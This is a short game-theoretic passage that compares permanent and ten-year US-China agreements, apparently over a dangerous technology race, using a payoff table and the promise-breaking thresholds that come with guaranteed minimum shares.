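The table shows what each agreement is worth to the two countries today, ignoring what they receive in the first ten years.

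| Agreement | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 1,202 | 8 |
| Permanent deal, dividing today's surplus equally | 5,597 | 4,403 |
| Ten-year deal with free renegotiation | 6,058 | 2,485 |
| Ten-year deal that guarantees each side at least 3,000 afterwards | 5,909 | 3,554 |

The United States gains a little from the expiry date and China loses far more, so China can again offer the United States better terms in return for a lasting deal. A permanent split of 6,500 to 3,500 would be better for both than a ten-year deal with free renegotiation. They could still review safety limits in year ten, when they would know more about the danger.

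If the United States and China do renegotiate their shares, a guaranteed minimum gives China most of the protection it would otherwise lose and takes little from the United States. It also weakens the incentive to race before the deadline. Without the minimum, the stronger side would increase its share from 6,989 units to 8,154 by raising its chance of winning from 90% to 95%. If the weaker side were guaranteed 3,000 units, the stronger side would gain only 11 units from the same increase.

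The stronger side could break this promise too, but a modest guarantee is easier to keep than an equal split. A guarantee of 3,000 units leaves the stronger side with 7,000, so it has a selfish reason to keep the promise rather than gamble on victory unless its chance of winning is above about 96%. With an equal split, that threshold is 92.5%. With a guarantee of only 1,000 units, it is about 99%.
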